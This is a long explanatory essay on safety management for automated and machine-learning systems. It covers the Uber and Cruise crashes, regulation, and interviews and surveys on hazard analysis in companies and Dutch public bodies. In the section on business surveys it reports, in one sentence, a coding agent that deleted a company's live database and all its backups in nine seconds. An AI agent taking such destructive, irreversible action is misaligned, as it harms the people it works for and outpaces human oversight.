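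Uber had rules, including a ban on using phones while operating a car, and a camera in every car pointed at the operator. Uber said managers checked the recordings at random, but it could not show how often, because it kept records only of checks that found a violation. The checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a recording of her before the crash.

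Even with so little checking, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy made breaking the rule a dismissal offence. The true number of violations may have been much higher, but managers could tell from 18 cases that the rule alone did not keep operators' eyes on the road. They removed the second operator in the middle of the same period.

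Applying Leveson's four control conditions (goal, action, model and observability) to the NTSB's findings shows which controller each gap affected. The NTSB does not use these conditions itself.

| Gap | Controller affected | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| No expectation that people cross away from crosswalks | Driving software | Model |
| Volvo's brake switched off, and Uber's own emergency braking restricted | Driving software | Action |
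| One operator instead of two | Operators | Observability |
| No effective measures against inattention | Managers | Model |
| Rare, undocumented spot-checks | Managers | Observability |
| No safety division, dedicated safety manager or safety plan | Managers | Goal |
| No application or safety plan required for testing | State of Arizona | Observability |

The managers misjudged their operators, a mistake they could have corrected by reading the research. People are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, and they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and on a passenger ship that ran aground. Vasquez had completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving.

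The goal condition fits this case less well. Uber had safety rules, and its managers presumably did not want crashes. But keeping the tests safe was nobody's main job, so nobody had a clear duty to consider together the disabled brake, the one-second wait and the missing second operator. Each of these decisions made the remaining operator's attention more important. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for accidents involving AI, cites an earlier analysis that also found undue pressure to deliver a working system and more road data than staff could review promptly.

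Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The state had little basis for acting sooner because it had not required companies to apply for permission or to explain how they would manage the risks.

### How the NTSB arrived at "inadequate safety culture"

The NTSB defines safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect an organisation's approach to safety management. Its investigators judged Uber's culture mainly by its practices, which they compared with the four parts of a safety management system (SMS):

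- Safety policy sets out the methods, processes and organisational structure. Uber had no safety plan and enforced its drug-testing policy only sporadically.
- Safety risk management identifies where the organisation needs new controls or has to change existing ones. Uber had too few backups for software that it knew to be unfinished.
- Safety assurance continually checks whether the controls work and looks for new risks. Uber had the cameras for this but rarely used them.
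- Safety promotion covers training and communication. Uber gave operators at least three weeks of training, but the phone rule was part of a larger booklet, and operators did not sign it individually.

The NTSB found weaknesses in all four and concluded that Uber's inadequate safety culture had created conditions that contributed to the crash, and specifically to Vasquez's long distraction. The argument is partly circular, because investigators inferred a poor culture from missing practices and then described their absence as a consequence of the culture. They also counted the lack of drug tests as evidence of a poor culture, although they ruled out operator impairment as a factor in the crash.

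The evidence for the individual gaps is stronger. Simulations and track tests indicate what the Volvo brake would have done. Regular review of the recordings would probably have exposed Vasquez's phone use, if she behaved on earlier trips as she did on the last one. A safety manager's effect is harder to estimate, because that person would have had to recognise the danger and persuade the people who wanted more cars on the road.

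The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system with all four parts. Uber had stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The software no longer waited before emergency braking, and it kept its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

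Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams and hired people with long experience in safety management to run it. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. Uber expected to finish the safety management system by 2024, but it sold the Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora, another self-driving developer, in January 2021. The case therefore adds little to the limited evidence on whether such systems reduce accidents.

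### Blame and the operator

Under its rules, the NTSB does not assign fault but must determine a probable cause. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

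Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the website of the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

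LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, a news report on the hearing, quotes the prosecutor as saying that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with no second employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". Authorities said she was watching a television show, but her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. She had earlier told investigators she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity.

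Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, accepts almost all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that investigators tend to call whatever happened last the "cause" and whatever happened earlier a "contributing factor". He would instead ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Vasquez had a few seconds at most, while Uber had months, large resources and access to the research on complacency. By the same test, Green also puts much of the responsibility on Herzberg, who could have waited for the car to pass.

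*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly argues that Uber may have arranged for Vasquez to be legally liable, but did not support her well enough for her to properly bear moral responsibility. Uber had failed to prevent complacency, and people's roles in the system were not clear to everyone.

These arguments are stronger as criticism of Uber than as a defence of Vasquez. Research on complacency explains why an operator's attention wanders, but it is a weaker excuse for choosing to watch a television show, if that is what she did. Still, Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, so it had reason to expect another to do the same. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He accused Uber's managers of automation complacency too, because they had removed the second operator when everything seemed to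 be going well.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Five years later, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked too late, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet.

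The car was attempting to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, as Cruise had programmed it to do after certain collisions. The software had mistaken this collision for a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the car had evidence of her presence, because a camera showed her legs and one wheel spun as her body held the car back. Engineering consultants hired by Cruise found an error in the car's map but no hardware or software failure. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the problem was a situation the designers had not provided for.

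Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should have waited for a remote operator's approval before moving. Contractors at a support centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. They seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged someone before the company met officials on 3 October. At those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event and waited for questions, without mentioning the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because the company had not disclosed the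 dragging.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and Cruise published their report in January 2024. They found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, notes that Cruise paid for the review. Koopman stresses a more serious limitation, which is that the review excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices. The report therefore explains why regulators lost trust in Cruise, but not why Cruise let a car that had hit someone move off before a human had checked.

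Cruise is a less clear example of missing safety management than Uber. It already had senior safety staff, some of whom were among the nine people who left in December 2023, and it had a remote support centre and a crisis team. Its main organisational failure was in reporting, from the contractors to the crisis team and from the company to the state. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety research, discusses both crashes and concludes from Cruise's that automated driving also requires companies to handle incidents well. Unlike Uber, Cruise had no operator in the car to blame, so the consequences fell on its managers, including the chief executive, who left. Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer.

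### Rules for companies that test and run driverless cars

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states regulate how people drive them. A car driven partly by software does not fit this division well. In 2019 NHTSA had no safety standard for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit a "safety self-assessment" on 12 topics, but did not require one or evaluate those it received. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

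The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these reports compulsory and evaluate them. It also urged Arizona and other states to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the Senate as the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2019) said the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests.

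State rules varied widely when the NTSB compared them in 2019:

- Arizona set no special conditions for tests with an operator in the car, so another company could still have tested as Uber had. For cars without one, it wanted a written statement that they met a few basic requirements, which it had no process for verifying.
- California required a permit, trained operators, earlier testing under controlled conditions and reports of crashes. For tests with nobody in the car, it also required continuous remote monitoring of the vehicle's status.
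- Pennsylvania asked for a plan to deal with tired or inattentive operators, and above 25 mph for either a second operator or extra training. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had done so. Officials said that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced these terms.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often their software disengaged or an operator took over. Critics pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software continue in situations where a more cautious company would have stopped it.

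In June 2021 the federal regulator, NHTSA, also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. This gives it information about accidents but not about how a company manages safety beforehand. None of the state rules that the NTSB described in 2019 required a full SMS, and the NTSB recommended one only to Uber. California's permit is the closest equivalent to the Navy's submarine certificate, because the state can refuse it or take it away. The state used that power against Cruise three weeks after the crash.

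## What machine learning practitioners in companies say about the gaps

After a woman's death, investigators learned how Uber managed safety by questioning its staff and examining its records. Few other companies that use machine learning have gone through such an inquiry. Outsiders know about them mostly from employee interviews and business surveys, in which people describe their own workplaces and nobody checks the answers.

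### Research on using machine learning and on its safety

A group at McMaster University in Canada suspected that engineers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems, such as cars, faster than anyone was studying whether the results were safe. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, tested this by counting papers from 2015 to 2020 in 16 journals and conference series on safety, software engineering and machine learning. They found 140 relevant papers of three types, and counted a few of them twice:

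- 38 applied machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems.
- 36 dealt with the safety of systems that contain machine learning.
- 74 used machine learning as a tool for safety analysis, for example to study accident reports.

The first two totals are almost equal, which surprised the researchers. They thought their search might have missed papers that never mention safety, such as some on driving software, so they searched two more conference series, on intelligent vehicles and transport, for machine learning alone. This time they found a large gap. In six years, one series had no papers on the safety of systems containing machine learning, and the other had only a couple.

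The second search was biased towards confirming their suspicion, because it counted any use of machine learning in a vehicle as safety-critical. Researchers may also have published their safety work elsewhere. The original 140 papers include several on the safety of automated driving from a conference for safety engineers, so the people building self-driving software and the people assessing it may have been attending different conferences. That would still be a problem, but a smaller one than if nobody were assessing the software. Papers on safety also became more common in 2020, and Askarpour and colleagues concluded that their suspicion would have been correct before then.

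Publication counts show what researchers study. They say little about what companies do before they release a product.

### Eight interviews from 37 requests

In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) investigated how companies search for hazards in products that use AI. They approached 37 people through personal contacts and referrals, and eight agreed to a half-hour interview. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering.

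The researchers had expected more of their contacts to agree to interviews. They suspect the subject is sensitive because an employee who admits knowing about a risk may expose the company to liability. Two of the eight asked to see the questions first to get approval to talk. The researchers also learned that some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards at all, to avoid being culpable later. Managers in such an organisation lack observability, one of the four control conditions, because they cannot act on hazards that nobody has looked for.

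Eight of the 37 people asked took part, which is a respectable response to a request of this kind. It is hard to conclude much from the absence of the other 29. Many were probably busy, and some may have worked for careless companies or for careful ones with strict lawyers.

Only one of the eight interviewees described a formal process that the company tracked. The interviewees said such processes exist mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, people saw hazard analysis as slow and had little incentive to do it. One interviewee developed a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another's company knew about specialised hazard-tracking software but would not pay for it, so the team used spreadsheets.

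The interviewees also described a team that did not invite its designer to discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Some small companies employed only data scientists and expected them to do the engineering as well, and these teams tended to consider what could go wrong with the model but not with the product around it. One company rewarded employees for thinking about safety by paying a bonus to anyone who had reported a potential failure in writing, but only if the failure then happened.

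Eight interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are.

### How reviewers at six companies manage risk

A larger study followed in the summer of 2022. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies, most of them for about an hour. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers who reviewed other teams' systems, eight were managers and two were engineers. Four of the companies were large multinationals, and most participants lived in North America.

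All 30 participants worked on what the study calls social and ethical risks, such as a product that works badly for some groups of people or denies them opportunities. They had no common definition of these risks. Some meant harm to users or society, others meant breaches of the company's published AI principles, and a few meant violations of human rights. One product manager said that sociologists start from harm, while engineers often think about failure. Many participants saw some value in loose definitions, because a strict one might exclude the harms of a new technology. But loose definitions also caused misunderstandings and delays.

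Participants usually began an assessment by listing possible harms. They read about similar technologies, imagined best and worst cases, and worked through questions the company had written. When they had the money and time, they liked to involve people from the communities the product would affect. Engineers then tested the system. Their accuracy tests were routine, but one of them described the tests for social and ethical risks as "bespoke for every project". Some managers also examined how the product team worked, for instance whether it measured anything besides performance.

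Finding a problem did not guarantee that it would be fixed. The people who found problems were often ethicists and social scientists outside the product team, so they had to persuade engineers to change the model. Engineers tended to propose technical remedies such as filters or new training data, while ethicists and designers preferred changes to policies, explanations or the user interface. Some fixes would take months or years. The companies had no clear rules on which fixes had to come first, so the order usually depended on the product team's priorities and resources.

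Rismani and colleagues call these practices "disjointed". Somebody carries out most of the steps, but a problem found at one stage does not reliably lead to action at the next. For example, several product teams may use the same dataset to test their products. One product manager could not say whether the research team that made the dataset or the managers of those products had to check that it represented the right people.

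Participants lacked observability and had trouble with the model condition, two of the four control conditions. After a product's launch, they had no rigorous way to discover harm unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported it. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which they would need in order to see how its parts affect one another.

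Participants blamed incentives for much of this. Their companies rewarded researchers for publishing papers and product teams for launching products, and risk assessment slowed both down. An ethics analyst said that this work generates no revenue and may delay a launch. Even people who wanted to do it had little time. One participant said they had a month to build a dataset of inputs that might make a product misbehave, and worried about the blind spots of whoever thought up the inputs. A programme manager said that some teams were deciding what was fair enough without guidance, and asked whether they would be liable if they were wrong.

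### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

In the second half of each interview, Rismani and colleagues introduced two methods from safety engineering. FMEA lists how each component or step can fail and with what effect, while STPA identifies unsafe control actions and their causes. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for about ten. The researchers alternated the order of the methods between interviews so that it would not bias the answers.

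Participants strongly agreed that either method would give their work more structure. Many liked the fixed sequence of steps in FMEA, and a few said it resembled what they already did. Participants liked STPA because it starts with the people affected and what they could lose, and covers the connections between a model and its surroundings.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) requires an analyst to list a model's functions, but a research scientist pointed out that the functions of a large model are spread throughout it and have no clear boundaries. FMEA also requires a score for how likely each failure is, and another scientist said that for some social harms, nobody knows whether the likelihood is 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Several participants noticed that FMEA has no step for considering how people interact with the system.

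STPA has such steps, but an ethicist warned that modelling social life as control loops requires simplified stand-ins that will be inadequate. Others wondered where to draw the system's boundary if the harm is, for example, ecological. Both methods seemed hard to apply to a language model or image generator with no defined use, or with many. Participants also asked whether they should be protecting the company, the users or society at large, which neither method specifies.

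Participants raised objections about their companies' time and expertise. A product manager said that the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person and change what they reward. Participants expected STPA to require more cooperation between teams and, because it was less familiar, more training. They wanted any method to be simple, and were interested in STPA only if someone could show them concrete evidence of its benefits.

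The participants had no expertise in safety engineering and were giving first impressions. They had little time with either method, and too little to comment properly on the last step of STPA. They may also have been polite about ideas their interviewer had introduced. The study is better evidence about the obstacles to adopting the methods, which participants knew from their own work, than about how well the methods would perform. Rismani and colleagues stress that neither method can determine whether a product should exist. For instance, an analysis might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but it would not address the objection that this classification should not be automated.

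### What traditional safety engineers say about their own work

Safety engineers in established industries already have the structure that these participants wanted. In *System Safety Practice*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) surveyed 124 of them online in summer 2017, 93 of whom completed the questionnaire. Many worked in aerospace or the car industry, and more than half came from Germany, Britain or the United States. The researchers recruited mainly through online groups and their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the profession.

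The respondents were not confident that their methods would work for machine learning. When they rated the methods and standards available in seven fields, including drones, medical applications and automated driving, those for applications based on AI and machine learning came last, with a median rating of "not adequate". Forty-nine per cent agreed that conventional methods such as FMEA had become too difficult to apply to complex new technology, and 32 per cent disagreed. STPA might be an alternative, but only 16 respondents knew it or other methods based on STAMP, while 90 knew FMEA or its variants. A machine learning company looking to hire an STPA expert in 2017 would have found few, even among safety engineers.

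Safety engineers also could not easily have provided the evidence that Rismani's participants asked for. Gleirscher and Nyokabi searched for published studies of whether the approaches in use prevent or reduce the contribution of software and control systems to hazards, and found none.

About 65 per cent of the safety engineers surveyed considered their own contribution to be of high or very high value, but only 37 per cent thought that colleagues outside safety valued it that highly. More than a third said that economic factors often strongly influenced how their organisations handled hazards. However, respondents most often described safety in their field as a necessity independent of cost, and some said that their findings were taken seriously. One in aerospace said that safety was part of the basic engineering there and did not get left out.

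The comparison suggests that machine learning companies could adopt every textbook method and still have some of the same problems, because product managers could still ignore the people who use those methods to look for hazards.

### Business surveys from 2025 and 2026

More companies have adopted policies on responsible AI since these studies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders that Stanford University ran with the consulting firm McKinsey in 2024 and 2025, covering several regions but not China. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24 to 11 per cent, and the share with no department mainly responsible for AI governance fell from 9 to 5 per cent. The average score on a four-point maturity scale rose from 2.0 to 2.3. A score of 3 means that all the necessary practices are in place, so the typical company was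 still introducing them.

Over the same period, leaders became less satisfied with how their organisations dealt with incidents. The share rating their response as "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 per cent, and the share saying it needed improvement rose from 13 to 21 per cent. The new policies may not have worked, but companies may also have had harder incidents to deal with, or learned from having a policy what a good response looks like. Only 8 per cent of organisations reported an incident in either year, so these ratings may come from a small group. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Even so, a quarter of respondents credited their policies with reducing the number of incidents, though this is only their impression.

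The leaders and the interviewed employees named different obstacles. The leaders most often mentioned gaps in knowledge and training (59 per cent), followed by budgets (48 per cent). Only 14 per cent mentioned a lack of executive support. That figure may understate the problem, since business leaders are unlikely to name themselves as the obstacle, and an analyst who has to plead with a product team might answer differently.

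Other surveys come from organisations that sell a remedy for the gaps they report. BSI, the British standards body, sells certification, and its *Trust in AI* (2025) follows its recommendations with a chapter called "AI governance journey with BSI". BSI's *Firms 'sleepwalking' into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (October 2025) presented an analysis of more than 100 annual reports and two polls of over 850 senior business leaders. About 24 per cent of the leaders said they had an AI governance programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*, and SecurityBrief UK reported that 30 per cent carried out formal risk assessments for weaknesses in AI.

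A year later BSI published *The cost of AI failure*. According to BSI's *Human by Design* (2026), it found that 38 per cent of organisations had a governance programme and 75 per cent had experienced an AI failure in the past year. The rise from 24 to 38 per cent agrees with the trend in the Stanford survey, provided that BSI asked similar companies both times. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) reports that fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents.

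IBM, which sells software for governing AI, commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives in September 2026. They worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that the results are executives' own reports and not an independent audit. The pollsters Forsa asked German companies about AI security, as dpa-AFX's *Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet* (2026) describes, and the consultancy EY asked British ones about oversight, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* describes. Their answers differ enormously:

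| Reported by | What organisations said they had | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | An AI incident | 8% |
| BSI | An AI failure in the past year | 75% |
| Nordqvist, for IBM | An AI incident that reached the board or senior leaders in the past year | About 80% |
| dpa-AFX, for Forsa | Processes for security incidents specific to AI | About 10% |
| SecurityBrief UK, for BSI in 2025 | Processes for recording AI problems or inaccuracies | 32% |
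| Mills, for BSI in 2026 | A formal process for managing incidents | Fewer than half |
| Infosecurity Magazine, for EY | Procedures for escalating an incident if an AI agent behaves unexpectedly | About 80% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. The Stanford survey used a definition of "incident" that requires harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of people's rights. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours might count as a failure but not as an incident. A German company with one good procedure for all security incidents would have to say it has none specific to AI, even though that procedure might work well. The samples also differ in country and company size. So none of these percentages can be taken as the overall share of companies without safety management.

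ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked how quickly organisations could halt an AI system after a security incident. The poll covered European companies, according to the OECD's *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026). Of the respondents, 59 per cent did not know and 21 per cent said within half an hour. Somebody else in a respondent's company may know how to stop the system at once, so these answers do not support ISACA's suggestion that most organisations might leave a faulty system running for more than half an hour. But even half an hour can be too long. Mills describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026, before anyone could have stepped in.

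Hardly any of these surveys connect missing controls to harm. Mills quotes one figure that seems to, from IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, which found that 92 per cent of AI-related breaches happened at organisations without basic access controls. This is weak evidence by itself, because organisations that had no breach may lack such controls just as often. To show that the controls help, IBM would need the same figure for comparable organisations that had no breach.

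### No process, no authority or only paper

People who complain that a company has no proper safety process may mean that it has no process at all, that its process cannot change any decisions, or that its process exists only in documents.

The simplest case is a company with no process, such as the 11 per cent of organisations without responsible AI policies or the small firms in Martelaro's interviews that left everything to their data scientists. In Rismani's study, which covered mostly large companies, participants from only four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews. Companies without a process need to decide who will look for hazards, when and by what method.

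Some companies have a process for assessing systems but give it no authority. In some that Rismani and colleagues studied, the ethics review was "opt-in", so a team in a hurry could skip it. In others, the people who assessed a system had no power to act on what they found. Traditional safety engineers described the same difficulty to Gleirscher and Nyokabi. One said that a safety requirement could not override an ordinary functional requirement, and another said that engineers outside safety always tried to justify or avoid the findings. These assessors and engineers need something like the power of the US Navy's submarine inspectors, who can refuse a certificate. More training or a better method would not help them much.

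The third complaint is that some safety processes exist only on paper. One of Martelaro's consultants said that some organisations carried out hazard analyses mainly to "placate newer talent", meaning recruits who expected their employer to care about such things. A safety engineer in the 2017 survey called safety at two former workplaces "a check box activity at best". Emergency plans can easily end up like this too. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71 per cent of organisations had never practised responding to an AI incident. Some of these organisations have no plan, and the rest cannot be sure that theirs works.

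The same company can have more than one of these problems. Uber had no safety division, and its managers seldom watched the recordings from cameras in its test cars. Some of the problems are harder than others to detect in a survey. Most surveys count policies because executives can easily say whether one exists, so a company that writes a policy and ignores it will appear to have improved. A researcher could find out whether reviewers have authority by asking when one last delayed or stopped a launch, and what happened to that reviewer afterwards. To find out whether staff can follow a process in practice, the researcher could look at the records of the last exercise or ask the staff on duty to switch the system off.

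## What Dutch public professionals noticed and what they missed

Families on benefits usually have only one benefits office, so they cannot go elsewhere if they distrust its software. Dutch public bodies use machine learning relatively widely, and the childcare benefits scandal gave them reason to think about what can go wrong. Delfos and colleagues interviewed people who work with such systems or supervise them, and compared their answers with system safety theory. The interviewees named five risk factors that fit the theory. They did not mention four other things that the theory treats as essential, and the researchers argue that policymakers should give these more attention.

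### Eleven interviews and 51 codes

The researchers interviewed twelve people from ten government organisations in eleven interviews, one of them with two people. Six worked for organisations that use machine learning: four data scientists, an operational manager and an organisational manager. The other six worked for agencies that supervise its use. The interviewees knew the field well but were not experts in system safety, so the researchers asked broadly about "the risks" and ways to reduce them. The researchers stopped interviewing when the last interviews produced little new.

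The researchers analysed the transcripts by labelling passages with codes. They took their initial codes from system safety theory and arranged them in five groups: institutional factors, technical factors, mitigation strategies, control conditions and accidents. As they read, they added 18 codes for other remarks about risk, ending with 41 codes and 128 quotations. A second person then coded the transcripts, and the list grew to 51 codes. The researchers went through all the interviews again with the longer list, which gave them 328 quotations. They grouped the codes into themes, which became the five risk factors.

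One remark could receive several codes. A supervisor said that much depended on whether an organisation really wanted to improve or was more interested in ticking boxes. The researchers coded this both as a risk factor (lack of safety culture) and as a control strategy (safety culture), reasoning that a missing control strategy can be read as a risk factor. That makes sense, since if training keeps caseworkers from misreading a score, a lack of training makes misreading more likely. But the 328 quotations are not 328 separate reports of danger, because an official who says that more training would help has not necessarily seen an untrained colleague make a mistake.

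### Five risk factors

Organisational complexity arises when several organisations, or several parts of one organisation, contribute to the same decision. Two interviewees from a supervisory agency described a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions. When everyone involved finally met, they discovered that the organisation receiving the data interpreted it differently from the one that had issued it. This was a failure of the model condition, one of the four control conditions (goal, action, model and observability), because the receiving organisation misunderstood what the data meant.

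Delfos and colleagues do not tie organisational complexity to a single condition, and other accounts of it suggest different conditions. A data scientist said whoever is responsible for a system should have the chance to prevent accidents, which is the action condition. An organisational manager pointed out that ministers answer for their departments' use of data science even if they have no affinity for it. Interviewees also said private suppliers make it harder to know who is accountable, and may misunderstand how an agency intends to use the system. One supervisor worried about overlapping responsibilities, because people who know a colleague is also responsible tend to assume all will be well.

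All the interviewees mentioned some feature of an organisation's culture. The organisational manager said that using machine learning carefully needs a very big investment, but that governments have become wary of large IT projects after many cases of overspending. Organisations therefore do "not get past a hobbyist level", the manager said. Others said that staff have to feel free to ask critical questions about a system; if they do not, the action condition fails.

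Lack of knowledge violates the model condition. Organisations rely on civil servants to check a model's output, but interviewees said that people without training in these systems do not perform meaningful checks. One supervisor said the problem can get worse when a system seems to work, because the organisation then hires cheaper staff to check it in place of an experienced employee, and over time nobody there can do the job by hand. People in six of the interviews said that managers lack knowledge too. A data scientist said that managers push for machine learning because it is "new and hip", although it isn't always the solution. Some organisations also depend on outside consultants, who take their knowledge with them when the contract ends.

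In six interviews, people said that the civil servants who work with the output lacked knowledge, but none of those civil servants were interviewed. A caseworker might have said that the screen shows a score without the reasons for it, or that the office allows five minutes per file. Delfos and colleagues similarly argue that an organisation can only blame operators for not knowing enough if it has worked out what they need to know, and that operators' errors usually have more to do with their working environment than with their abilities.

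The interviewees disagreed about the risk from poor data and algorithm quality. One supervisor did not think that things often went wrong in the technical details, while most of the others saw bias or weak predictions as a possible source of harm. A data scientist gave the example of a model that could be good at detecting fraud in one group of cases and bad at detecting it in others. If developers retrain the model on the fraud that investigators have found, it concentrates even more on the same group. Investigators cannot see fraud where they do not look, so this is best seen as an observability problem, although the researchers do not classify it that way. Another supervisor knew of an organisation that had used an algorithm even though it knew the measured accuracy was very low.

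System complexity also reduces observability. Some algorithms take their input from other algorithms, so one bad result can cause more. The data can be so specialised that even a data scientist, in one interviewee's words, understood "only part of that data". Public bodies may also have to reconstruct how they reached a decision long after they made it. Software can generate explanations of a model's output, but the same data scientist said it is very hard to determine what a good explanation is.

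The accidents interviewees had in mind were discriminatory decisions, breaches of privacy and the loss of any room to consider a person's circumstances. Some added that such accidents make the public lose trust in the government.

### Checklists and fear of blame

Organisations can choose from a growing number of checklists when they design a machine learning system. In four of the eleven interviews, two with data scientists and two with supervisors, people named checklists as a possible source of danger. One supervisor said that checklists make people stop thinking about safety. Delfos and colleagues connect this with Leveson's warning about organisations that spend their effort on proving a system safe on paper.

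A checklist can still be useful for steps people know but tend to forget, though it is less useful for finding a danger its author did not foresee. Delfos and colleagues suspect that general guidelines concentrate on the technology and the design phase because so much else depends on the local context. A form that has to suit every agency can include a question about whether the training data represents the population, but it is less likely to include one about whether the official who discovers a wrongly stopped payment is allowed to restart it.

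Interviewees also described a fear of blame. One data scientist said that organisations that try hard to be transparent are "punished most", and described a mistake that had led to a heavy political reaction, which was still making it difficult to develop algorithms openly four years later. The supervisors encountered the same fear as resistance to inspection. An organisational manager said that some organisations do everything they can to avoid having to comply with openness requirements. The fear also makes people reluctant to tell other agencies what went wrong, which adds to the lack of knowledge.

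For this reason, Delfos and colleagues warn that rules requiring transparency can backfire. They recommend moving towards what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a "just culture", which aims to balance accountability with learning from mistakes. This is harder in government than in most factories, because a family that has wrongly lost its benefit has a right to know who decided this and why. An agency cannot withhold this just because its staff learn better in private. Agencies could, however, share their mistakes with one another anonymously, an idea the researchers suggest for further study.

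### Four things the interviewees did not raise

Delfos and colleagues compared the interviews with the theory and identified four subjects that were missing or underemphasized. One was explicit safety goals and constraints. Interviewees named accidents they feared, but they did not describe an agency that had decided in advance which accidents its system must never cause. Without such a decision, the goal condition fails. The researchers give examples from the interviews for each of the other three conditions, but none of a failed goal condition.

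Interviewees also knew that systemic factors, meaning causes outside the technology, matter in design, but they spoke of biased data as something to correct inside the model. TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024), a news article about the study, quotes Delfos on why this falls short. Police record more crime in neighbourhoods where they patrol more often, so those neighbourhoods are overrepresented in the statistics, and a model trained on them repeats or reinforces the pattern. Developers can adjust the model's output, but the bias comes from how the police record crime, so the next batch of data will contain it again.

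Interviewees also said little about safety control structures, the levels of control that run from the legislature to the operator. They wanted clear responsibilities but did not specify what limits each level should impose on the one below. Some described citizens as controllers who can monitor the government's algorithms. Delfos and colleagues find this unrealistic because citizens fail all four control conditions. They do not know the risks or understand how the systems work, they have few means of intervening, and the systems often do not serve their interests.

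The remaining subject was drift towards higher risk. A model's code may stay the same for years, which makes the system look stable, while the organisation around it cuts staff or comes under political pressure to work faster. The researchers recommend expecting this at the design stage and giving staff ways to report when a system no longer works as its designers intended.

### How much the omissions prove

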